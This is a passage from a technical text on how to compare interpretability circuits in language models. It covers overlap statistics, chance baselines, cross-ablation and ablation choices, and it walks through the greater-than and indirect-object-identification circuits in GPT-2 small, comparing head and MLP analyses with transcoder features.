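$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index, $J = |A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$, is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. It is also low whenever one set is much bigger than the other. If $A$ has 20 components and $B$ has 60, including 18 of the 20, then $J = 18/62 \approx 0.29$, although $B$ contains nearly all of $A$. Precision and recall show this overlap. With $A$ as the reference, recall is 18/20, or 90%, and precision is 18/60, or 30%. A large circuit can easily have high recall, though, since the whole model has a recall of 100%. Trimming both circuits to the same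 size before comparing them avoids this problem.

If both circuits specify token positions, the sets should contain component-position pairs. Otherwise a head that matters at the second name in one circuit and at the last word in the other would count as a match.

Any cut-off discards information. With a cut-off at 23 components, the one ranked 24th counts the same as the one ranked 200th. Rank correlation uses the whole ordering. Kendall's version counts the pairs of components that appear in the same order in both lists. But most components barely matter to any one behaviour, so their order is largely noise, and they far outnumber the components that do matter.

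For comparing circuits, the overlap between the top of two rankings is more useful than a correlation over the full rankings. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) compared EAP-IG, the method it introduced, with ordinary edge attribution patching (EAP) on the edges of GPT-2 small. Over all edges, EAP's ranking was closer to that of activation patching. But EAP-IG's was closer on roughly the top 50 edges, and its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks.

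### How much overlap chance produces

Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, each with 8 heads and one MLP block, which makes 234 components. Suppose two methods each pick 23 of them, about 10%, at random. The expected number in common is

$$\frac{23 \times 23}{234} \approx 2.3$$

and the Jaccard index is about $2.3 / (46 - 2.3) \approx 0.05$. The chance of sharing exactly $k$ components comes from the hypergeometric distribution. If the model has $N$ components and the circuits have $n$ and $K$, it is

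$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

Here, two random circuits share seven or more components only about 0.3% of the time, so an overlap of seven is statistically significant. But significance is a very low bar for saying that two circuits are the same, because this overlap gives a Jaccard index of just 0.18 and leaves 16 of the 23 components in each circuit without a match.

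The calculation also assumes that every component is equally likely to be chosen, which is badly wrong for MLP blocks. A block is much larger than a head and does work that almost every task needs, so attribution methods tend to rank it highly whatever the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in two Gemma-2 models. Suppose each random circuit must contain 22 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and one head. Two such circuits share about $22 \times 22 / 26 \approx 18.6$ blocks on average, and the expected Jaccard index rises from 0.05 to about 0.68, even though the circuits are still chosen without regard to the task.

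Feature graphs translated into components are especially prone to inflated agreement scores. A graph with a few hundred features usually has some in nearly every layer, so its translation includes nearly every MLP block. One remedy is to score heads and MLP blocks separately. Another is to compute the chance level from random circuits with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks.

### The ceiling is lower than 1

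Two methods can disagree even when both use heads and MLP blocks as nodes. If they do, no feature circuit can match both of them perfectly. Li and Subramani's EAP-IG and RelP circuits, for instance, had a Jaccard index of only 0.23 for the same task. The Jaccard distance, $1 - J$, obeys the triangle inequality, so the average overlap of any third circuit with those two is at most

$$\frac{1 + 0.23}{2} \approx 0.62$$

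Even that is optimistic, because it requires a circuit exactly between the two. If the feature method is just another imperfect method, an overlap near 0.23 is a fairer expectation. A cross-level overlap of 0.20 would then be almost as high as the overlap between two component-level methods, even though it looks low compared with 1.

Repeating a single method does not give the same circuit each time either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors, and then the first five words again, and the model must produce the target. They ran ACDC three times, each time on a fresh sample of words about equally common in the training data. The edge overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.80 in the smallest model (70 million parameters) and 0.39 in the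 largest (1.4 billion). Between ACDC and EAP-IG circuits, the overlap ranged from 0.60 down to 0.28.

These figures are for edges, and a ceiling measured on edges does not apply to nodes. In Hanna and colleagues' experiments, circuits for different tasks had a node overlap of at least 0.25, while their edge overlap was often between 0.05 and 0.15. The ceiling should come from the same model, task and unit as the comparison. A complete comparison would also include a ceiling for feature circuits, from two dictionaries or two runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues regard it as an open question whether feature circuits vary as much as component-level ones.

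### Same causal effect

High overlap does not guarantee that two circuits do the same thing. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. An overlap score also gives each of a circuit's hundreds of edges the same weight, even if one is crucial. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, partly because EAP undervalued a single crucial edge, from the input embeddings to the first MLP block.

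They also ran circuits on each other's tasks. One task was to name a capital's country, and another was to name an object's category, such as "gems" for diamonds. The circuits for these two tasks had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. Over all pairs of tasks, node overlap and faithfulness correlated strongly, at 0.87. Much of this correlation comes from circuits with almost no overlap, which rarely work on each other's tasks. At intermediate levels of overlap, where most comparisons between heads and features are likely to fall, overlap predicted little about faithfulness.

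A more direct test is cross-ablation, which removes one circuit's parts and measures what happens to the other's. For a head and a group of features, it could go like this:

1. Patch the head with its value from a corrupted prompt and record the change in the metric, $e$.
2. Hold the features at their values from the corrupted prompt. With the features held there, patch the head again and record its remaining effect, $e'$.
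3. Compute the share of the head's effect that depends on the features, $1 - e'/e$.
4. Swap the roles, holding the head fixed and patching the features.

Suppose the head has an effect of 2.0 logits by itself and 0.3 logits once the features are fixed. Then 85% of its effect depends on the features. The head might write the features or read them, but either way both are on the same route. If its effect were still 1.9 logits with the features fixed, the head and the features would be on mostly separate routes.

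The reverse test can give a different result. If five heads write the same feature, fixing the feature may remove nearly all of each head's effect, while fixing one head removes only a fifth of the feature's effect. This difference makes sense because each head is only part of what the feature summarises, but it would be wrong to report the head and the feature as a one-to-one match.

Cross-ablation needs a control, because removing almost anything large from a model does some damage. Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set of components from outside it, matched in number and in the mix of heads and MLP blocks. They define the circuit's necessity as

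$$\frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

The equivalent for features would be a random group from the same layers that is active on the same tokens with similar strength. If fixing that group also cut the head's effect from 2.0 to 0.5, the 85% would be very weak evidence that the two circuits agree.

GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over part of the IOI task when other heads fail, so removing one part of a circuit can make another part matter more. If a head's effect rises from 2.0 to 2.5 when the features are removed, the share of its effect attributed to them is −25%. The test should also let attention patterns change, so that it can detect features that influence where a head attends.

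Low overlap does not show that two circuits have different effects. Bayat Makou and colleagues built separate circuits from words in four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a mixed control set. Overlap was higher within a band than between bands by 0.013 to 0.032, depending on the model, suggesting that the circuits were slightly specialised. To test this specialisation, they started with the edges that all five conditions shared and added the edges that only one band's circuit contained. The added edges helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest.

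Such a test can detect a real difference, as it did in small transformers trained on an artificial task in which one cue means "copy from the prompt" and another means "answer from memory". Ablations had already shown that the two rules relied on different components, and the same procedure found the difference in both structure and function. So it is reasonable to read the copying result as many circuits for one computation. However, the tests did not look for specialisation among the features inside a component, which a feature circuit might reveal.

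### Same algorithm

Two circuits with the same causal effect can still have different explanations. For the IOI prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", one explanation might be that the circuit finds the repeated name and copies the other one. A cruder explanation is that it copies whichever name appears first. Both predict "Mary". If the prompt instead begins "When John and Mary went to the store", the first explanation still predicts "Mary", but the second predicts "John".

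One way to compare two circuits is to turn each into a rule, predict from each rule how the model will respond to changed prompts, and then run the model to check. The changes need to be ones for which plausible rules make different predictions. More prompts from the original template would not distinguish two rules that make the same predictions on it.

Two circuits can produce the same outputs through different steps, so a stricter test changes an intermediate value. An interchange intervention copies an internal activation from one prompt into the run on another and checks whether the output changes as the rule predicts. If some heads carry the information that "John" is the repeated name, replacing their output with its value from a prompt where "Mary" repeats should change the answer to "John". If a group of features carries the same information, replacing their values in the same way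 should have the same effect on the same prompts.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a broad version of this test on their copying task. They replaced the residual stream at the final token with its value from a prompt in another frequency band. In models of 160 million parameters or more, the output matched the donor prompt's target at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. When they swapped between prompts from the same band in the first three layers, the output never matched the donor's target, so success depends on whether the information has reached the final token by the layer where the swap is made. Swapping the entire stream shows that the bands use interchangeable states, but not which heads or features carry the answer. Comparing two circuits would require swapping only the parts each one includes.

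Passing would still not prove that only one algorithm fits the network. The same paper describes an exhaustive search by Méloux and colleagues over small networks trained on logical functions, in which several different algorithms could pass the causal tests for one network. The number of passing algorithms grew quickly with network size. It is therefore best to report agreement on an algorithm together with the rival algorithms that the prompts and interventions ruled out.

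### Disagreement that comes from the measurement

Two researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same circuit if they ablate differently. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices involved in any ablation: how finely to divide the model; whether to replace nodes, edges or whole paths; what value to insert; at which token positions; whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. Among seven earlier studies, no two made the same six choices.

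The IOI circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference in Wang and colleagues' test, which replaced nodes with averages at particular token positions. Later tests of the same circuit gave different scores. Replacing edges instead of nodes raised the median well above 100%. Using values from individual prompts instead of averages lowered the score, as did replacing activations at every token position, and some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero.

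Averages also hid large differences between prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the ratio. Miller and colleagues computed a percentage for each prompt and averaged those, which gave much higher scores. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model barely prefers either name, because the denominator is then close to zero. The spread between prompts matters as much as the average when comparing a circuit with an attribution graph, since the graph covers only one prompt.

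The choice of ablation also affects which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its algorithm is known. At each token, the transformer computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the token's position. Replacing the edge's value with zeros destroys that information, so the edge is part of the circuit. Replacing it with the value from another prompt changes nothing, because the position is the same in both prompts, so the edge is not part of the circuit. Conmy and colleagues had tested three search algorithms that patch between prompts, but compared their results with the circuit defined by zeros, and all three seemed to miss parts of it. All three were perfect when compared with the circuit defined by patching between prompts. Sparse feature circuits and attribution graphs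 use different baselines, which can cause the same kind of disagreement.

Scores also depend on whether the test keeps only the circuit's edges. Many studies use what Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level scoring, which keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if at least one of them is in the circuit. Edge-level scoring keeps only the edges in the circuit. For the edges that all five of their conditions shared, accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 was higher under source-level scoring than under edge-level scoring, by 0.22 in the smallest Pythia model and 0.85 in the largest. Head circuits often come with node-level or source-level scores, while an attribution graph specifies individual edges. Comparing those scores directly with a graph's edge-level score would make the head circuit look far more complete than it is.

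Gradient estimates add errors of their own. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with real activation patching on 14 combinations of model and task. They took the five heads with the largest real effects and divided the average error by the full range of real effects. The result ran from 7% for greater-than prompts in Gemma-2-2B to 69% for factual prompts in Pythia-410M. In many cases, the estimate also picked out the wrong heads:

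| Model and task | Share of the true top five heads recovered |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 87.6% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 69.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 46.2% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 31.3% |

Attribution patching can miss an important head even in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, where it does best. Head 11 in layer 4, which attends from each token to the one before it, has the seventh-largest real effect, 0.765, but attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th. A circuit of the 20 heads with the largest estimated effects would leave this head out, and a feature circuit that correctly included its computation would appear to disagree.

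The error arises because attribution patching treats the metric as a straight line. If $\delta$ is the change in a head's activation and $H$ is the matrix of the metric's second derivatives, the largest missing term is usually

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta$$

Adding this term raises the estimate for head 11 in layer 4 to 0.404 and moves the head up to 12th place. Most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network responding to the change, so examining the component alone does not reveal the problem.

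Zhang and Wang also tried attribution patching on SAE features at two layers of GPT-2 small during the IOI task. The estimates correlated with the results of real activation patching at above 0.999. One likely reason is that the term attribution patching leaves out grows with the square of the change, and replacing a single feature changes much less than replacing a whole head. If that holds elsewhere, using attribution patching at both levels would give accurate scores for features and unreliable scores for heads. Real activation patching is practical for the few dozen heads near the cut-off, and it removes this source of disagreement.

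### What to hold fixed

- **Model:** use the same weights for both circuits. A base model and its chat version are different models, and so is a copy with transcoders but no error terms.
- **Prompts:** score both circuits on the same ones. An average over a dataset is a poor match for a graph of one prompt, especially as IOI circuits differ between sentence templates.
- **Output metric:** use the same quantity, such as the logit difference between the same two answers.
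- **Baseline input:** compare both circuits with the same corrupted prompt, or count both from zero.
- **Ablation:** insert the same kind of value, into nodes in both cases or edges in both cases, with attention either free or frozen throughout.
- **Token positions:** either keep them separate in both circuits or sum over them in both.
- **Circuit size:** after translation, compare equal numbers of heads and equal numbers of MLP blocks.

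## The greater-than task in GPT-2 small

Given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small usually continues with a number above 11. One group has explained this with a circuit of heads and MLP blocks, and two others with transcoder features. All three studied the same model on nearly the same sentences, so this is the most direct comparison between components and features. However, several of their disagreements come from differences in how they chose and scored the parts.

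### The task

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". They varied the noun (120 things that can last, such as "siege" and "marriage"), the century (the 1100s to the 1700s) and the last two digits of the start year (02 to 98), which they call YY. GPT-2 reads 1732 as two tokens, "17" and "32", so the next token should be a two-digit number greater than 32. They left out years such as 1700 because GPT-2 reads them as a single token.

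If $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit answer $y$, their main metric is the probability difference:

$$\sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

GPT-2 small scored 81.7%, and its top prediction was always a valid year. A model that ignored the start year and always answered 99 would also score well, so the model was also tested on cutoff sharpness, defined as $p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$, where it scored 6.0%. The probabilities also drop for years more than 15 to 20 after the start, probably because events in GPT-2's training text rarely lasted longer.

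### Seven heads and four MLP blocks

Hanna and colleagues found the circuit by path patching. Their corrupted prompt was the same sentence with the last two digits of the start year changed to 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, which makes wrong answers more likely.

The first experiment patched each component's direct path to the logits. The largest effects came from the last four MLP blocks, 8 to 11, and from head 1 in layer 9 (head 9.1). An MLP block at the last token has no direct access to the start year, so attention heads have to move that information there. Patching backwards from the MLP blocks showed that MLP 9 relies on head 9.1, while MLP 8 relies on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

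All seven heads attend from the last token to YY. To see what the heads write to the last token, the researchers multiplied each head's output by the matrix that produces the logits, a technique called the logit lens. YY itself got the highest logit, so the heads copy the start year without comparing it to anything.

The comparison happens in the MLP blocks. The outputs of MLPs 9 and 10 favour exactly the years after YY, and MLP 11 favours roughly the first 50 years after it. MLP 8's output has no such cutoff, and it turned out to work mainly by influencing the later blocks:

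| MLP block | Drop in performance, direct path patched | Drop in performance, paths through later MLP blocks patched |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 is the last block, so it can only affect the logits directly. Later descriptions sometimes omit the distinction between direct and indirect effects. For example, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists all four blocks as directly boosting the years after YY.

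To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues ran its paths on the real prompt and the rest of the model on the 01 prompt. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's, with a slightly sharper cutoff. When they swapped the two prompts, the difference fell to −36.6%. A longer version of the circuit, which starts from the input tokens and adds MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0, gave a difference of 71.5%.

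The longer version of the circuit traces what the heads move, but it leaves their queries uncorrupted. The heads' attention to YY varies with the year and is fairly low when YY is 01. Corrupting the queries and keys lowered performance by 15% compared with the shorter circuit, whereas corrupting the values destroyed it. Most of the behaviour therefore depends on what the heads move, which an attribution graph can trace, but the 15% depends on where they attend, which a graph with frozen attention can't explain.

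Results from other component-level methods do not all match this circuit. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) measured direct contributions to the logits and also found the peak in layer 9, with head 9.1, MLP 9 and MLP 10 contributing most. But *Beyond Patching* (2026), which analyses gradients, places GPT-2 small's greater-than computation in two attention heads and finds no MLP block with the role that an MLP block plays in Pythia-160M. The method can evidently detect MLP blocks, so a failure to detect them is unlikely to explain the conflict. Path patching is the better reference here because it measured how the answer changes when the MLP blocks receive the wrong year.

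### What the neurons compute

MLP 10 has 3,072 neurons. When Hanna and colleagues patched each neuron's direct path to the logits, most had almost no effect. They then drew a heatmap for each important neuron, with a row for every start year and a column for every possible end year ZZ. Each cell is

$$a(YY) \cdot w(ZZ)$$

where $a(YY)$ is the neuron's activation for that start year and $w(ZZ)$ is its fixed weight on that answer.

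No single neuron can compute greater-than, because every row of its heatmap is the same pattern multiplied by a different number. For example, a neuron might have a weight of +0.5 on the answer 40, and an activation of 2 when the start year is 30 and 4 when it is 60. It would add 1.0 to the logit of 40 when the start year is 30, which helps, but 2.0 when the start year is 60, where 40 is a wrong answer. The correct pattern has its cutoff in a different place in every row, so it takes many neurons to produce. Adding up the contributions of the top ten neurons gave a rough version of greater-than, and using 100 or 200 gave a sharper one.

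Many of the important neurons barely respond to the start year. The fourth most important one favours later years whatever the start year is. The third contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 but has a distinct pattern for the rest.

The whole circuit may still be a lookup table, with heads that deliver YY and MLP blocks that have memorised which years come after it. The circuit's internal states place the start years in numerical order, which is evidence for something more general, but removing the directions that carry this order made little difference to the answers. Erasing all the year information that a linear method could read from the heads' outputs only reduced the score from 81.7% to 64.7%. GPT-2 also uses the circuit where it shouldn't. When a prompt gives the year a war ended and the model has to fill in the year it started, the model still predicts a later year.

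### Transcoder features in MLP 10

Dunefsky and colleagues applied their per-layer transcoders to the greater-than task. In their graph for a single prompt, features in MLP 10 had large attributions, and earlier features activated them through head 9.1. The component-level circuit also includes MLP 10 and head 9.1.

They then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and picked the MLP 10 features whose activations varied most. They traced the inputs to these features back through head 9.1 to features in MLP 0, and then to the tokens that activate those. Two-digit numbers ranked near the top of these tokens, even when they used only the weights and no prompt, although only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers. Each of the MLP 10 features that varied most responds to start years in a certain range and promotes the years that follow.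 A few such features with different ranges could produce approximately the right cutoff for any start year.

Transcoder features and neurons were each ranked by how much their activations varied. For every $k$ from 1 to 100, the top $k$ were kept and the rest set to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the features gave a higher probability difference than the neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance. That feature favours all two-digit years about equally, so it does not help distinguish later years from earlier ones. Without it, a handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, and many more neurons were needed to do as well. The transcoder never fully matched the original model.

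This is good evidence that the transcoder gives a shorter description, but the test favours the transcoder in two ways. It has 24,576 features to choose from, eight times the number of neurons. It was also trained to reproduce the block's output from a few active features, whereas each neuron normally contributes to that output alongside thousands of others. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that this second advantage matters in Gemma 3 4B. Keeping only the most active neurons gave poor predictions, but after they trained one linear correction on those neurons' output, the predictions were closer to the original model's than a transcoder's were.

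The scores are also not directly comparable with those of Hanna and colleagues. Dunefsky and colleagues calculated probabilities over the two-digit answers alone, so any probability the model gives to other tokens does not lower its score. Their 100 prompts also include YY = 99, where no two-digit answer is correct and the score is always −1.

### A cross-layer transcoder on one prompt

The interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on GPT-2 small with 100 million tokens of web text for *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. The CLT has 49,152 features for each of the 12 layers, or 589,824 in total, of which an average of 79 are active at once. Goodfire reports a token accuracy of 59%, which presumably means that a model using the CLT in place of its MLP blocks predicts the same next token as the original model that often.

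Goodfire built one attribution graph, for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely next tokens, the researchers took the 16 features with the strongest edges to it, all at the last position. This gave 160 features before they removed duplicates. They then ran about 100 versions of the sentence with different start years and drew the same kind of heatmap for each feature. They selected some of the clearest and most interesting features to describe, so these are not a representative sample:

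| Feature | Start years that activate it | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all, with little variation | Favours years above 12, especially above 60 |
| 407684 | Nearly all, with little variation | Favours years above about 15 and strongly suppresses earlier ones |
| 451291 | Many, but not all | Favours years above 39 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | Favours years from 10 to about 30 and suppresses later ones |
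| 349410 | 11 only | Favours years around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Favours years in the same low range and suppresses later ones |

The first of these has the strongest edge to the answer 18. In ordinary text, it activates before the later dates in a series, including one written in Roman numerals. But in the test sentences, it favours 62 even when the start year is 90.

Other features respond to number patterns that have little to do with size. One favours even answers when the start year is odd, and it has the sixth-strongest edge to the answer 20. In ordinary text, it activates just before the second half of a contrast, such as on the "and" in "pros and cons". Another feature favours multiples of five. A third responds mostly to start years ending in 1 and favours answers ending in 2.

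### Where the two levels agree

The three studies used the same weights, but the rest of the set-up differed:

| | Component-level circuit | Per-layer transcoder | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts used to choose the parts | About 490, with varied nouns and centuries | 100, varying only the start year | One |
| Basis for choosing | Effect on the probability difference | Variation in activation | Edges to the ten most likely answers |
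| Baseline | The same sentence with 01 | Zero, in the ablation test | None; contributions count from zero |
| Attention | Can change under patching | Frozen in the graph | Frozen |

In all three accounts, information moves from the start year to the last token, where late MLP layers turn it into a preference for certain answers. In Goodfire's graph, a dense group of features leads from the token "11" to the end of the sentence.

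The agreement on heads is weaker. Dunefsky and colleagues confirmed the role of head 9.1 but did not describe roles for the other six heads in the circuit. Goodfire examined only features at the last token and did not compare heads. Computing the head loadings for the edges from "11" would show whether the same seven heads carry them.

The MLP blocks are also difficult to compare exactly. Goodfire places feature 425104 in layer 8, which fits a scheme that numbers the features layer by layer. If the features are numbered that way, all nine described above read from layers 7 to 9, although MLP 10 has the largest direct effect of the blocks in the path-patching table. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a feature in layer 8 may supply part of MLP 10's output, and Goodfire did not break down each feature's output by the layer it writes to.

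### One prompt or many

Goodfire found its features less tidy than the neurons. Some act like lookup entries for a few start years, while others hardly depend on the start year. The company suggests that combining results from many prompts might remove distracting features and give a cleaner circuit.

A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a feature has activation $a$ for a share $p$ of the start years and zero for the rest. The variance of its activation is

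$$a^2\, p\,(1-p)$$

The variance is about $0.01a^2$ for a feature that responds to one start year in 100, and $0.25a^2$, or 25 times as much, for one that responds to half of them. It is zero for a feature that is equally active for every year. Dunefsky and colleagues ranked features by variance, so they were likely to find features that cover a range of years and to miss both kinds that seemed odd in the CLT.

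A graph built from a single prompt doesn't show how many years a feature responds to. If the prompt says 1711, a feature that responds only to 11 can have as strong an edge as one that responds to half of all years. Each start year may well have its own narrow features, as Goodfire suggests. If so, the graph could be accurate for 1711 and still give a poor idea of how the model handles years in general.

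The number of prompts does not explain why narrow features exist. It also matters less for the broad features, because some neurons are broad too. Goodfire compared its heatmaps with those of the top three neurons, which depend on the start year more than many other neurons do. The fourth neuron, which favours later years whatever the start year, looks very much like feature 425104.

### Features that the metric cannot detect

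The parity feature has no counterpart in the component-level account, but the metric would probably not have detected one. The probability difference adds up the probabilities of all years after YY and subtracts those of all the others. Shifting probability from odd years to even years changes both sums very little. Cutoff sharpness compares YY + 1 with YY − 1, which are either both odd or both even, so it would also miss most of the effect. The same argument applies to multiples of five, at least for the probability difference.

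An attribution graph instead shows what raised the logit of one particular answer. The number 20 is greater than 11, even, and a multiple of five, and all three facts can contribute to its logit. So the parity feature could be a real part of how GPT-2 selects among the valid years, even though it doesn't help exclude the invalid ones.

Feature 402486 favours small numbers. This seems to work against the task, but the model also has to avoid implausibly late years, and after 1711, a preference for years below about 30 helps with that. MLP 11 does something similar by favouring only the next 50 years or so, which would give the feature at least a partial counterpart in the component-level circuit.

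The 01 baseline would hide some of the broad features too, because patching doesn't change a feature that is equally active for 1711 and 1701.

### The effect of sparsity

In a joint post by researchers at five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think the narrow features probably result from how transcoders learn. Training penalises active features but adds little penalty for a large dictionary.

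A transcoder could represent the start year with nine features that mean "above 10", "above 20" and so on up to "above 90". For the year 75, seven of them would be active. It could instead have a separate feature for every year, with only one active at a time. This second option needs about ten times as many features, but it is sparser and more precise, and a dictionary with 49,152 features per layer is easily large enough for it.

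The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on this task by changing the sparsity penalty and checking whether the narrow features widen. The per-layer transcoder also has a sparsity penalty, yet its top features cover ranges of years. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because choosing features by variance would have hidden most of the narrow ones. Transcoders produce similar lookup features for addition, where they also seem to lose the geometric structure of the model's number representations.

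Narrow features would be consistent with the component-level circuit, because each MLP block is a single node in that circuit and may or may not contain a lookup table. It is harder to tell whether the lookup entries exist in GPT-2 itself or only in the transcoder.

Retraining the CLT on GPT-2 small with different random starting values would show whether the feature for start year 11 comes back. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a similar test on a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, training pairs of per-layer transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Of the roughly 32,000 features in each transcoder, about 9,800 recurred in the other, and about 7,600 of those closely matched a single neuron in the model. Features that did not match a neuron were much less likely to recur. These results come from newer models with a different kind of MLP block, so we can't use them to predict what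 would happen in GPT-2.

### Features that write to several layers

Goodfire summed the vectors that a CLT feature writes at different layers, then calculated the feature's effect on the answers. It cautions that a method designed for the original model's components may not work properly on a CLT.

This cannot explain the narrow features or the broad ones. If a feature reads at layer $\ell$, each cell of its heatmap is

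$$a(YY) \left(\sum_{i \ge \ell} d^{\,\ell \to i}\right) \cdot u_{ZZ}$$

where $d^{\,\ell \to i}$ is the vector it writes at layer $i$, and $u_{ZZ}$ is the direction that raises the logit of ZZ. The sum doesn't depend on the start year. Adding up the layers can therefore change which answers a feature favours, but only its activation determines which start years it responds to.

A neuron's heatmap shows only its direct effect on the answer. The heatmap of a CLT feature in layer 8 sums what the feature writes to layers 8 to 11, so it may also include work that the original model does in MLPs 9 to 11. This may be why Goodfire found features in layer 8 that favour later years, although the direct output of MLP 8 has no cutoff between earlier and later years. A fairer comparison would use each neuron's total effect, including its effects through later blocks.

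The original model might not work as the CLT describes, either. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and found that features that wrote more to later layers tended to match individual neurons less, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They consider this preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful to the model. In GPT-2 small, one could test this by suppressing the narrow features on many start years and checking whether the real model's answers change as the features' heatmaps predict. Goodfire's analysis includes no such interventions, so the agreement for the CLT covers only where information travels, and the causal effects remain untested.

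## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

In the greater-than task, attention heads copy the start year and MLP blocks do the comparison. Indirect object identification (IOI) depends much more on attention. GPT-2 small has to predict one of two names in the prompt, and it does this mainly by controlling where a few late heads attend. An attribution graph built on MLP transcoders holds those attention patterns fixed, so researchers looking for features in this task have mostly used other tools, such as SAEs trained on attention outputs and methods that split attention scores into parts.

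### The prompts

Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Each template comes in two orders. The correct name comes first in answer-first prompts, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and second in answer-second prompts, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer to both is "Mary".

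GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification well. Over 100,000 prompts, it gave the correct name a higher logit than the incorrect one 99.3% of the time. The logit difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name's probability averaged 49%.

### Seven classes of heads

According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit finds all the names in the prompt, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one that remains. They sorted its 26 heads into seven classes (head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, and "S" stands for the subject, here "John"):

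| Class | Heads | Where they attend | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | From the token after the first "John" to the first "John" | Record which token came before |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is repeated, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | From the second "John" to the token after the first | Give the same signal by another route |
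| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | From the last token to the second "John" | Steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | From the last token to "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | From the last token to "Mary" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly from the last token to one or both names | Take over if the Name Movers fail |

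The evidence for the Name Movers is the most direct. On average, they give 59% of their attention to the correct name. To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the residual stream at each name through a head's OV matrix and converted the result into logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for every Name Mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they patched the S-Inhibition heads' effect on the Name Movers' queries, the Name Movers' attention shifted from "Mary" to the first "John".

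Path patching also showed whether earlier heads affect a later head's queries, keys or values. Previous Token heads affect the keys of Induction heads, and S-Inhibition heads affect the queries of Name Movers. A graph with frozen attention can't include either connection. It can include what the S-Inhibition heads copy from the second "John" through their values, and what the Name Movers write to the output.

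### How well the circuit holds up

The circuit's faithfulness score of 87% leaves many questions about the model's computation unanswered. Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they knocked out all three Name Movers, but the logit difference fell by only 5%, which led them to discover the Backup Name Movers.

If the circuit is complete, removing the same heads from it and from the full model should leave both with similar scores. This was true in tests that removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets that left a gap of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original logit difference. Every head in the circuit contributed something, though some contributed only about 1%.

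Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the algorithm instead of the list of heads. They repeated the correct name in the middle of the prompt, by putting "Mary was happy" between the opening clause about the store and "John gave a drink to". Both names now occur twice, so discarding the repeated ones leaves no answer. They also tried prompts with a third "Mary". These are the average logit differences in favour of "Mary":

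| Prompt | Full model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Original format | 3.48 | 3.12 |
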